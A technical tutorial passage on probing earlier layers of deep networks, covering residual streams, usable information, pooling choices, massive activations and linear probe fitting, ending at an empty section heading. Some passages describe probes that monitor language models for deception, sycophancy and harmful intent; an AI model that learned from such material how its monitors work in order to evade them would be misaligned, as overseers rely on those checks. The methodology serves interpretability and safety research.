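# Probing and Extracting Features from the Earlier Layers of Deep Networks

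## What an earlier layer's latent space is and why one would read it

A deep neural network computes its output in stages called layers. The input (an image, a sentence, the readings of a particle detector) enters as a list of numbers. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last list is the output. The list that a layer computes for a particular input is that layer's activation. Activations are vectors, and researchers call the vector space that contains a layer's activations its latent space. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute internally, search these spaces for directions or regions that correspond to something recognisable, such as stripes in a photograph or the tense of a verb.

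An earlier, or intermediate, layer is any layer between the input and the final layer. Its relative depth is its position in the network as a percentage, from 0% at the input to 100% at the output. The standard tool for reading a layer is a probe, a small classifier or regressor trained on a frozen network's activations to predict a chosen property. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed fitting a probe at every layer.

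### Cutting a network in two

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, write a network as a chain of functions, for instance $f(x) = f^{(3)}(f^{(2)}(f^{(1)}(x)))$. One can cut such a chain at any link. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, use the notation

$$f(x) = h_l(g_l(x)),$$

where $g_l$ comprises the first $l$ layers and $h_l$ the rest. The activation at layer $l$ is $g_l(x)$. With a small $l$ almost all of the network sits in $h_l$; with the largest possible $l$, only the last step does. Nothing in the notation favours one cut over another. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) describes any layer as a pivot, from which one can look back towards the input or forward towards the target.

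The equation holds only if $g_l(x)$ includes every number that the later layers use. This is always true in a plain chain of layers. Many modern networks have connections that skip layers, so $g_l(x)$ can miss some of these numbers if the network is cut in the wrong place.

The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is the main case. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as follows. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. A series of blocks follows. Each block contains an attention layer and then a small feedforward network, the MLP, and both work the same way: they compute something from the token's current vector and add the result back to it. This running vector is the residual stream. After $l$ blocks it equals the embedding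 plus everything the blocks have added so far:

$$r_l = e + \sum_{k=1}^{l} (a_k + m_k),$$

with $a_k$ and $m_k$ the outputs of block $k$'s attention layer and MLP. At the end a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Cutting the network between two blocks captures everything the earlier blocks pass on, because the residual stream is the only channel from one block to the next. A cut inside an MLP misses the information that the stream carries around it. Because each block adds its output to the stream, activations have the same number of dimensions at every depth, and whatever a block writes stays in the stream unless a later component subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. They also point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes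 to it, without changing the model's behaviour. So there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything, and analysts look for directions instead. Elhage and colleagues expect the stream's activations to be unusually hard to interpret because, halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding MLPs have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the full activation at a layer is a table of $T$ vectors, one per token. Attention heads copy information between these vectors. An analyst who records only the last token's vector has one row of the table.

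Convolutional networks, long the standard for images, pose a similar choice. A layer's activations form a grid of positions, each with a number of channels, and each channel responds to a local pattern. Kim and colleagues, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), flatten the grid into one vector of width × height × channels. Schmalwasser and colleagues count 100,352 numbers in this vector after the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. One can instead read the channels at a single position. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) explains that this lets an analyst locate a concept within the picture, which is hard to do from the flattened layer. "The latent space of layer 10" can mean either space, so a reported result is hard to interpret without knowing which was used.

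### Why analysis began at the final layer

Training gives the final layer a special position because the training data specify what the output should be but leave the behaviour of the other layers open. In classifiers, according to Alain and Bengio, the loss directly pushes the last layer to become linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide the classes there, and any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that practitioners commonly read the penultimate layer because research suggests that later layers draw on larger regions of the input and capture more abstract concepts. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the final hidden layer of a classifier that separates real astronomical detections from artefacts, because high-level abstractions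 are expected to be strong there. The corresponding belief about language models is that earlier layers capture only low-level cues. Skean, Arefin and colleagues dispute this in *Layer by Layer* (2025).

Sometimes the final layer is the right one to read. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) studies an eight-block transformer that reconstructs the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. The part of the model that outputs the direction receives only a single vector from block 8, so that vector is the one to read to find out what information this part can use.

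Another reason to read an earlier layer is that a network may compute intermediate results that its output doesn't show. For example, a language model asked for the capital of the country where Kyoto is located may first identify Japan and then Tokyo. Neither the question nor the answer contains the word "Japan", so if the step exists, researchers have to look for it in the layers between input and output.

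Later layers can also lose detail. Alain and Bengio point to experiments that search for an image that reproduces a given layer's activation. The reconstructions suggest which details the layer preserves, and for some tasks a surprising number are gone by the last layers of a convolutional network. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues considered a similar possibility in the neutrino model. Their main analysis applies a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few directions at a time out of a large learned dictionary, to the vector from block 8. They also trained one on the corresponding vector at each block to test whether some concepts are represented in earlier blocks. If a single feature tracked a concept at an early block and none did at block 8, that alone would not show whether the network had discarded the information or spread it over several features.

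The activation at layer $l$ is also available before the rest of the network has run, so a monitor can react to it before there is an output, and a system that needs only that activation can skip the remaining layers. For warnings, the time gained by using an earlier layer can be small. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (2024) uses measurements from all layers to detect unreliable answers to ambiguous or unanswerable questions. If a monitor raises the alarm at the end of the question, before the model writes an answer of several hundred tokens, the final layer would give almost as much warning as an earlier one, because nearly all of the lead time comes from checking before the answer is written.

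### Later layers cannot add information

Information theory seems to settle which layer is best. The mutual information $I(P; A)$ between a property $P$ and an activation $A$ is the amount, in bits, by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $P$. Let $A_l$ be the activation at layer $l$. The network computes $A_{l+1}$ from $A_l$ alone, so someone who already has $A_l$ learns nothing more about $P$ from $A_{l+1}$. Hence

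$$I(P; A_l) = I(P; A_l, A_{l+1}) \ge I(P; A_{l+1}).$$

The data processing inequality implies that no layer contains more information about the input, or any property of it, than the layer before it. This assumes that each layer is a complete cut, meaning that all information from the input to later layers passes through it. A single token's vector in a transformer is not a complete cut, so it can gain information about the prompt from one layer to the next as attention brings in information from other tokens.

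Language models may lose no information about the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard decoder-only transformer (the usual kind of text generator), two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last token. The distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the weights, and such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. One setting of the weights that gives the prompts different vectors is enough to rule out the first case. Random initialisation then avoids the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move the weights into it. The team also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same vector. Since the last vector is a function of the full activation at any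 layer, the full activation at every layer also identifies the prompt.

The first layer contains at least as much information about the input as any later layer, but a later layer can still be more useful. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained robot controllers on each layer of three frozen vision-language models, using two simulated benchmarks. The best layer was never the first or the deepest in any of the six pairings of model and benchmark. It was the 3rd of 28 in one pairing and the 31st of 36 in another.

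### Usable information

The inequality doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contain more information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the photograph. Nikolaou and colleagues provide a more practical example in their prompt-recovery experiments. Their algorithm tries candidate tokens, runs each through the model and keeps the one whose activation matches. Using the activations of one layer of GPT-2 Small, it recovered 20-token prompts without error in 28 seconds on average. An older method, which searches for approximate prompts by following gradients, recovered nothing in more than 6,000 seconds. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes the problem as having exactly one correct answer that is difficult to compute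 efficiently.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this into a definition. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, for example all linear classifiers. The family must include the option of ignoring the input. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(P \mid A)$ be the lowest average log loss that any member of the family achieves when predicting $P$ from $A$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(P \mid \varnothing)$ the lowest it achieves without seeing $A$. The usable information is the difference:

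$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to P) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(P \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(P \mid A).$$

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information when $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear regressions with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information is proportional to $R^2$, the share of variance explained. Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors, but usable information is easier to estimate when $\mathcal{V}$ is reasonably simple, because the error of the estimate then shrinks predictably as the sample grows.

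Usable information can rise from one layer to the next. In the paper's example, an intercepted encrypted message has the same mutual information with the enemy's plans as its plain text does, but a reader who cannot break the cipher gets almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that there is no violation, since the processing only makes existing information easier to use. The second wording is safer because the inequality still holds for mutual information. In a trained network, the processing also draws on knowledge stored in the weights. The question about Kyoto determines the answer "Tokyo", but a simple reader could not produce that answer from the question's words.

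### A worked example: XOR

Take two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with all four combinations equally likely. The label is their exclusive or (XOR): 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1, and otherwise 0. The textbook network of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville has one hidden layer with two numbers,

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. (These are the two entries of the activation $g_1(x)$; the function $h_l$ from earlier is something else.) The output is $h_1 - 2h_2$.

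| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

No straight line separates the XOR classes in the input, so a linear classifier can reach at most 75% accuracy, for instance by answering 1 whenever $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds one half, which fails only on (1, 1). After the hidden layer, $h_1 - 2h_2$ gives the label every time. However, the layer makes $x_1$ harder to recover. A linear classifier can read $x_1$ from the input with 100% accuracy, but the hidden layer maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, so no classifier can tell them apart and the best accuracy falls to 75%. The hidden layer also contains an intermediate result that is not visible in the output, because $h_2$ is 1 only when both bits are 1.

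In bits, the comparison looks like this, with logistic regression as the linear reader:

| Property | Where | Mutual information | Usable information (linear) | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | input | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| XOR | hidden layer | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| $x_1$ | input | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| $x_1$ | hidden layer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |

The mutual information never rises, as the inequality requires, but the linear usable information about XOR rises from zero to its maximum. In the first row, accuracy is 75% even though the usable information is zero bits. Log loss penalizes a confident mistake on the fourth input so heavily that the best linear predictor assigns a probability of one half to every input. Accuracy can therefore be above chance even when the same kind of reader has no usable information.

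The loss of $x_1$ depends on a coincidence in the weights. If the weight on $x_2$ is changed from 1 to 1.01 in both hidden units, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) map to slightly different points, (1, 0) and (1.01, 0.01), and the hidden layer again contains the full bit about $x_1$. A linear probe still gets only 75%, because the point for (0, 1) lies on a straight line between those for (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have the opposite value of $x_1$. A linear probe's score of 75% is therefore consistent with the layer having lost half of the bit or kept all of it. A more flexible probe can distinguish the two cases. For example, a small decision tree on $h_1$ recovers $x_1$ perfectly from the altered network but still gets 75% on the original.

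## Recording activations and fitting a probe at every layer

To compare the layers of a real network, an analyst runs it on labelled inputs and saves one vector per layer for each input. The analyst then fits the same type of probe at every layer and scores each probe on held-out inputs. Plotting the scores by layer gives a depth profile. Most decisions come before the fitting, and changing which token's vector is saved can affect a score more than changing the layer.

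### Choosing the site

Deep-learning libraries let an analyst attach a hook to any component of a network. A hook is a small function that copies the component's output whenever the component runs. A transformer block has four natural places for a hook, and *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which traced decisions about pain and pleasure inside a language model, recorded all four: the residual stream entering the block, the output of the attention layer, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream leaving the block. The stream leaving one block is the stream entering the next, so only one needs to be saved. If a probe fails on the stream before a block and succeeds after it, the block has either introduced the property or made it easier to read.

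The stream, as the only channel between blocks, is the right site for asking what the later layers have to work with. The attention and MLP outputs show what one block contributed. For a linear probe the two views fit together exactly. A probe with direction $w$ gives the stream after block $l$ the score

$$w^\top r_l = w^\top e + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left(w^\top a_k + w^\top m_k\right).$$

One can therefore trace a high score back to the embedding, attention layers and MLPs that produced it.

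The same sum may explain why the residual stream can be hard to probe. Block 15's output is added to the outputs of fourteen earlier blocks, which may vary a great deal for unrelated reasons. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) compared the sites using probes for harmful intent in chemistry. It measured them with a version of AUROC that uses a logarithmic scale to give most weight to very low false-alarm rates. Standard AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In three models, probes on attention and MLP outputs beat probes on the residual stream by 7% to 12%. The result covers only one subject area, so it's a reason to try several sites when detection is the goal, but weak evidence that the stream is worse in general.

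Layer numbers are a common source of error. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) treats the embedding as layer 0, so a model with 32 blocks gives 33 vectors per token, and layer 14 is the output of the 14th block. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) numbers the first block 0, so layer 14 is the output of the 15th block.

### Choosing the token

Most probes need one vector per text, not one per token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) lists three common ways to get it: take the last token's vector, average over all tokens, or take the maximum over tokens. The last token is popular because each token in a text generator attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last one can draw on the whole text. Analysts often count positions from the end so that texts of different lengths line up at the last token.

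Averaging has a convenient property when the probe is linear. If $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the token vectors, then

$$w^\top \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} x_j\right) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} w^\top x_j,$$

so it makes no difference whether one averages the vectors or the scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its baseline probe by the right-hand side. The individual scores can also show which words drove the result.

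The maximum does not have this property, and two different procedures are called max pooling. One takes the largest value of each coordinate separately, so the resulting vector may not resemble any token's vector. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) includes this procedure in its comparison. The other procedure scores every token with the probe and keeps the highest score. An attention probe avoids the choice by learning how to weight each token. Its score is $\mathrm{softmax}(A\theta_q)^\top A\theta_v$, where the rows of $A$ are the token vectors, $\theta_q$ determines the token weights, and $\theta_v$ does the classifying.

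The best choice depends mostly on where in the text the evidence is. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for three behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 blocks. Whether a conversation has high stakes tends to depend on the whole conversation. On real conversations unlike the training data, the best probe that averaged over tokens reached an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.69 for both last-token probes. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), the last-token probes did better, because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging diluted the difference.

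Sadeghi and Becker got similarly mixed results in three models. Averaging lowered AUROC by 0.007 to 0.016 compared with the last token when the probe measured the truth of an answer. It raised AUROC by 0.006 to 0.015 for the sentiment of a review, but none of these gains was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Using the highest token score was worse in every case, by up to 0.10. However, they computed the direction at the last token, so the loss shows only that this direction works badly at other tokens. A direction computed from all tokens might do better.

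The pooling rule also changes what the probe finds. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) computed the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the same layer, once from last tokens and once with max pooling. The two directions were nearly at right angles, and removing the first left the second essentially intact. Reports of such a direction therefore need to name the pooling rule as well as the layer.

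Some tokens should be left out of the pool. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, a system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive, and the model then begins to state a fact in the same words either way. A probe fitted on the system prompt's tokens can just detect the word "deceptive", so they used only the tokens of the fact, which were 7 of the 56 tokens in one example. For the high-stakes probes, they removed the chat template's formatting tokens, which were the same in both classes and made up 53% of a training text.

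Storing the token IDs along with the activations makes it easier to find text-processing errors, which can change a result even when they are small. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that a headline result changed sign because saving the prompts to a spreadsheet format had left Windows-style line endings in them, which altered the tokens.

Averaging activations over tokens is also a trap with contrast pairs, which are two copies of a text that differ in one respect. If they differ only in the last token, all earlier activations are identical, because they don't depend on later tokens. Subtracting one copy's average from the other's then leaves only the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens, so averaging adds only a dependence on length. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirmed this on 5,030 true and false statements.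 Its mean-difference probe labelled 66% of the statements as true with the averaged differences, and 55% without the division by length.

### Reducing the size of image activations

In a convolutional network, a layer's flattened grid of positions and channels can be huge. Alain and Bengio report that the first few layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, contain a few million values each. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so a linear probe needs 1,000 weights per value, which take up several gigabytes.

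To reduce the number of values, they kept a random subset for Inception v3, using the same subset for every image. For ResNet-50, they pooled each channel over all positions, which leaves one number per channel. This gives 2,048 numbers after the network's last block, 49 times fewer than in the flattened grid. They advise against learning a projection to fewer dimensions, because the projection matrix can be larger than the probe it was meant to shrink.

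Pooling discards location, so a probe on pooled activations can test whether a picture contains a dog but not whether the dog is on the left. A random subset of the activations keeps some information about location but loses most of the values.

### Massive activations and the first token

A few numbers in a language model's residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named them massive activations and loosely defined one as a value above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median size in its layer. In one middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four values in that layer were massive, all in two fixed coordinates, and they occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Some other models have them only at the first token,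 and others also have them at words such as "and" and "of".

The extreme values appear suddenly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one layer in each model examined, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B, after which they barely change. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes a rise, a long plateau and a fall. In Qwen3 8B, counting attention layers and MLPs separately, the 14th of 72 components adds the extreme values to the residual stream, and the 70th and 72nd cancel them by adding values of opposite sign. An analyst who looks only at the model's input and final layer would miss them.

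The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This map moves the token's representation towards a direction that an early MLP amplifies enormously. In seven models, more than 98% of tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so later in a text.

The model's accuracy depends on these values, although they carry almost no information about the input. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average over many texts left accuracy unchanged, so the activations work like constants.

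The first token is close to useless for probing. It cannot attend to later tokens, so its activation contains no information about the rest of the text. If every prompt opens with the same beginning-of-sequence token, the first activation is identical across prompts. In models without such a token, the first word differs between prompts, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a block, makes the vectors of tokens with massive activations nearly identical.

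Including the first token in an average distorts it. In LLaMA2-7B, a value of 2,622 in one coordinate of that token's vector adds about 131 to the average over a 20-token text and about 13 over a 200-token text, while ordinary values are around 0.2. That coordinate of the average then mostly measures text length, and a probe can use it whenever one class has longer texts. A full stop has a similar effect, since a text that contains one has extra massive activations. Dropping the first token doesn't remove these, so it helps to plot the size of every token's vector at every layer and exclude the outliers. The same outliers cause trouble for sparse autoencoders. They also occur in vision transformers, where Sun, Chen and colleagues found them at varying positions in the image.

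An analyst should keep the beginning-of-sequence token in the prompt and discard its activation before averaging. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that when the token was removed from the prompt, massive activations disappeared in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models and shrank in Gemma 3, but all the Gemma models became worse at predicting text.

Newer designs may reduce the problem. In a pilot experiment, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) added a gate to the attention layers of a small model, and the average largest value fell from 74.9 to 36.2. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520 by normalising each component's output before adding it to the stream.

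### Scaling and storage

Even ordinary activations differ greatly in size between models. At about 44% relative depth, Sadeghi and Becker measured typical vector lengths of about 10 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Lengths can also grow from layer to layer within a model, as each block adds its output to the residual stream.

Activation scale affects any probe with a penalty on large weights. If activations are 4,000 times larger, a probe can make the same predictions with weights 4,000 times smaller, which makes a penalty on the squared weights 16 million times smaller. If every layer uses the same penalty setting, part of a depth profile may reflect only the growth of the residual stream.

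The usual solution is to standardise each layer's activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The means and standard deviations come from the training data and are applied to both training and test data. Bajwa and Poesio do this before fitting logistic regression. To express the resulting direction in the original units, one divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation. An alternative is to divide all of a layer's activations by a single number, such as the average vector length, which leaves their directions unchanged.

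Storage is easy to calculate. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 values, at two bytes each, produces

$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes}$$

per token, about a quarter of a megabyte. Saving one token from each of 10,000 texts takes 2.6 gigabytes. Saving every token takes 524 gigabytes if the texts are 200 tokens long. A sensible compromise is to save the last token, the mean and the coordinate-wise maximum while the model runs, which needs 7.9 gigabytes and keeps all three options open. One run of the model gives the activations at every layer, so the extra layers cost disk space but hardly any computation.

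Two bytes per number are usually enough for storing activations but can be too few for calculating with them. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) at first ran one type of probe in bfloat16, a common two-byte format. The probe compared two scores in the thousands that differed by about 1, but neighbouring bfloat16 numbers of that size are 8 to 16 apart. Rounding erased the difference, and the version of the probe that averaged over tokens scored near chance. Converting to four-byte numbers fixed the problem.

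### Fitting the probe

For a property with two classes, a linear probe is a direction $w$ and a threshold. The common methods differ in how they find $w$.

Logistic regression models the probability of the positive class as

$$P(y = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

and searches for the $w$ and $b$ with the lowest log loss, usually plus a penalty on $\|w\|^2$. For more than two classes, Alain and Bengio use the softmax version, with one weight vector per class. The problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. They also block the probe's training signal from reaching the network, which would otherwise adapt to the probe.

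The mean difference needs no search. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the average activations of the two classes, the direction is

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

A probe that uses the difference between the class means as its weights is quick to compute, but it ignores how much the activations vary within each class. If the classes lie far apart along some coordinate and also spread widely along it, that coordinate gets a large weight and adds mostly noise.

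The Fisher discriminant corrects for the spread. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the within-class covariance matrix, the average of the two classes' covariances weighted by class size. The discriminant is

$$w_{\text{Fisher}} \propto \Sigma_W^{-1} \Delta\mu,$$

which maximises the gap between the class averages relative to the spread within the classes. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other way of scoring gives a higher AUROC.

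In practice the inverse often doesn't exist. An activation may have 4,096 coordinates, and with fewer texts than that, the data show no variation at all in some directions. Adding a constant $\lambda > 0$ to the diagonal of $\Sigma_W$ solves this and gives a family of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu.$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, the covariance has little effect and $w_\lambda$ points almost exactly along the mean difference $\Delta\mu$. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, $w_\lambda$ approaches the Fisher discriminant, provided that $\Sigma_W$ has an inverse. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma_W$ are the directions in which the data vary independently. If the variance along one of them is $v$, the formula multiplies that component of $\Delta\mu$ by $1/(v + \lambda)$. This shrinks high-variance components relative to low-variance ones, and $\lambda$ determines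 how large the variance must be before the shrinking matters. After decomposing the covariance once, an analyst can try many values of $\lambda$ with almost no extra computation.

Because activation sizes differ between models, Sadeghi and Becker measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate, which is about 0.01 in LLaMA and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. For truth and sentiment in all three models, the best probes had $\lambda$ near $\tau$ and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new texts from the same datasets, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference. A depth profile based on mean differences can therefore seriously understate how well a linear probe could perform.

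Logistic regression is closely related to this family. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, it finds the Fisher direction given unlimited data. As the penalty becomes very strong, its direction approaches the mean difference, so the penalty acts much like $\lambda$. With few examples and almost no penalty, it tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on a few examples near it.

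The mean difference sometimes works better than logistic regression when the test data differ from the training data. On two new datasets, Bajwa and Poesio's last-token deception probes reached an AUROC of 0.70 with the mean difference and 0.57 with logistic regression, although logistic regression with averaging reached 0.72. The mean difference is also used for steering, though the best direction for changing a model's behaviour is often not the best one for reading it.

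### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that a layer has only two coordinates and that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance:

$$\Delta\mu = (2, 1), \qquad \Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The class averages are 2 apart along the first coordinate, where the standard deviation is also 2, and 1 apart along the second, where the standard deviation is 0.5. The second coordinate therefore separates the classes better, because its gap is two standard deviations and the first coordinate's is one.

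For any direction $w$, the separation in standard deviations is

$$d' = \frac{w^\top \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_W w}}.$$

The mean difference $w = (2, 1)$ gives $d' = 5/\sqrt{16.25} = 1.24$. The Fisher discriminant is $(2/4,\ 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4)$ and gives $5/\sqrt{5} = 2.24$. AUROC is the probability that a random example from the positive class scores higher than one from the negative class. The difference between their scores has a mean of $d'$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

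| $\lambda$ | Direction $w_\lambda$, up to scale | Separation $d'$ | AUROC | Angle to $\Delta\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (0.5, 4) | 2.24 | 0.94 | 56° |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.8) | 1.79 | 0.90 | 37° |
| 2.125 (equal to $\tau$) | (0.33, 0.42) | 1.57 | 0.87 | 26° |
| infinite (mean difference) | (2, 1) | 1.24 | 0.81 | 0° |

The mean difference does worse than the second coordinate alone, which has a separation of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. The two ends of the family are 56 degrees apart even though they come from the same data and are meant to capture the same property.

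Here the best $\lambda$ is zero because the covariance is known exactly. When we estimate the covariance from a limited number of texts, some directions appear to have low variance only by chance, and a small $\lambda$ gives them too much weight. This is probably why Sadeghi and Becker's best probes had $\lambda$ near $\tau$.

Standardising the coordinates before taking the mean difference improves the separation in this example. With equal numbers in both classes, the coordinates have total variances of 5 and 0.5. After standardising, the mean-difference direction in the original units is $(0.4, 2)$, and the separation rises from 1.24 to 2.19, nearly that of the discriminant. The improvement may be smaller in a real layer, where the coordinates are correlated, because the discriminant corrects for correlations and standardising does not.

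Converting AUROC to $d'$ is useful near the top of the AUROC scale. A rise from 0.96 to 0.98 is the same size in AUROC as a rise from 0.50 to 0.52, but about six times as large in standard deviations. A depth profile that seems flat at high AUROC may therefore hide real differences between layers.

### Splitting the data

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide up to 4,097 points in any way one likes, as long as the points are in general position. A probe with 1,000 training texts can therefore fit random labels perfectly, and its score on those texts means nothing. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* fitted and scored its probes on the same prompts, and makes no claim that they would work on others. (Control tasks, which train probes on arbitrary labels, are another check on this kind of flexibility.)

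A random split is not enough if the data contain related texts. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness data consist of 817 questions with about seven answers each, labelled true or false. If two similar true answers to one question fall on opposite sides of the split, a probe can do well by recognising the topic. Sadeghi and Becker therefore kept all answers to a question on the same side, and likewise resampled whole questions to compute their error bars.

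Splitting a contrast pair between the training and test sets can have the opposite effect. The test text closely resembles a training text with the other label, which pushes its score toward the wrong label, and a probe on a layer with no information about the property can score below 0.5. Bajwa and Poesio kept every pair within one fold of their five-fold cross-validation, which fits the probe on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, five times.

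Choosing $\lambda$, the pooling method or the layer requires data separate from the test set. If someone tries 32 layers with three kinds of pooling and reports the best test score, they are reporting the highest of 96 results, which chance tends to inflate. Sadeghi and Becker checked for this by choosing the best direction at each layer on one held-out set and measuring it on another. This did not substantially change their results.

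Positive examples are often scarce while negative ones are plentiful, and it can help to train on the extra negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam detectors on the activations of Gemma-2-9b. They gave errors on the rarer class more weight so that the majority class didn't dominate training. With 1 to 10 spam messages, using 1,750 legitimate messages instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 on average. The advantage disappeared with 50 to 150 spam messages.

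More negatives also make the direction more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, kept the positive examples fixed and repeatedly drew new random negatives. For both logistic regression and the mean difference, the variance of the direction fell roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of negatives, so halving the typical error takes four times as many negatives. Extra negatives cannot remove the error from having too few positives. Using the same texts at every layer keeps some of this sampling noise out of the comparison between layers.

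### The first depth profile

Alain and Bengio applied the method to ResNet-50, which has 16 residual blocks. Their probes predicted the same 1,000 ImageNet classes as the network. The probes' error on validation images fell from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last, where guessing would give 0.999. The error fell at every block except the eighth, where it rose from 0.76 to 0.77. At that block the network shrinks the grid of positions and doubles the number of channels.

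Alain and Bengio interpret this regularity, which training does not directly enforce, as a "greedy" aspect of how deep networks build up their representations. Part of the improvement could come from later probes having more inputs, since the probes read one number per channel and the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048. This can't explain all of it, because the error also falls from 0.77 to 0.51 between the eighth block and the thirteenth, where the number of channels stays at 1,024.

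The choice of labels also affects which layer does best. These probes predicted what the network was trained to output, so the last layer would be expected to do best. Later work probed other kinds of model for other properties and found different curves. In the three language models Sadeghi and Becker studied, probes for truth and sentiment did best near the middle. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the AUROC for truth rose from 0.89 at 13% of the depth to 0.96 at 44%, then fell to 0.94 at 88%.

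## Checking what a depth profile shows

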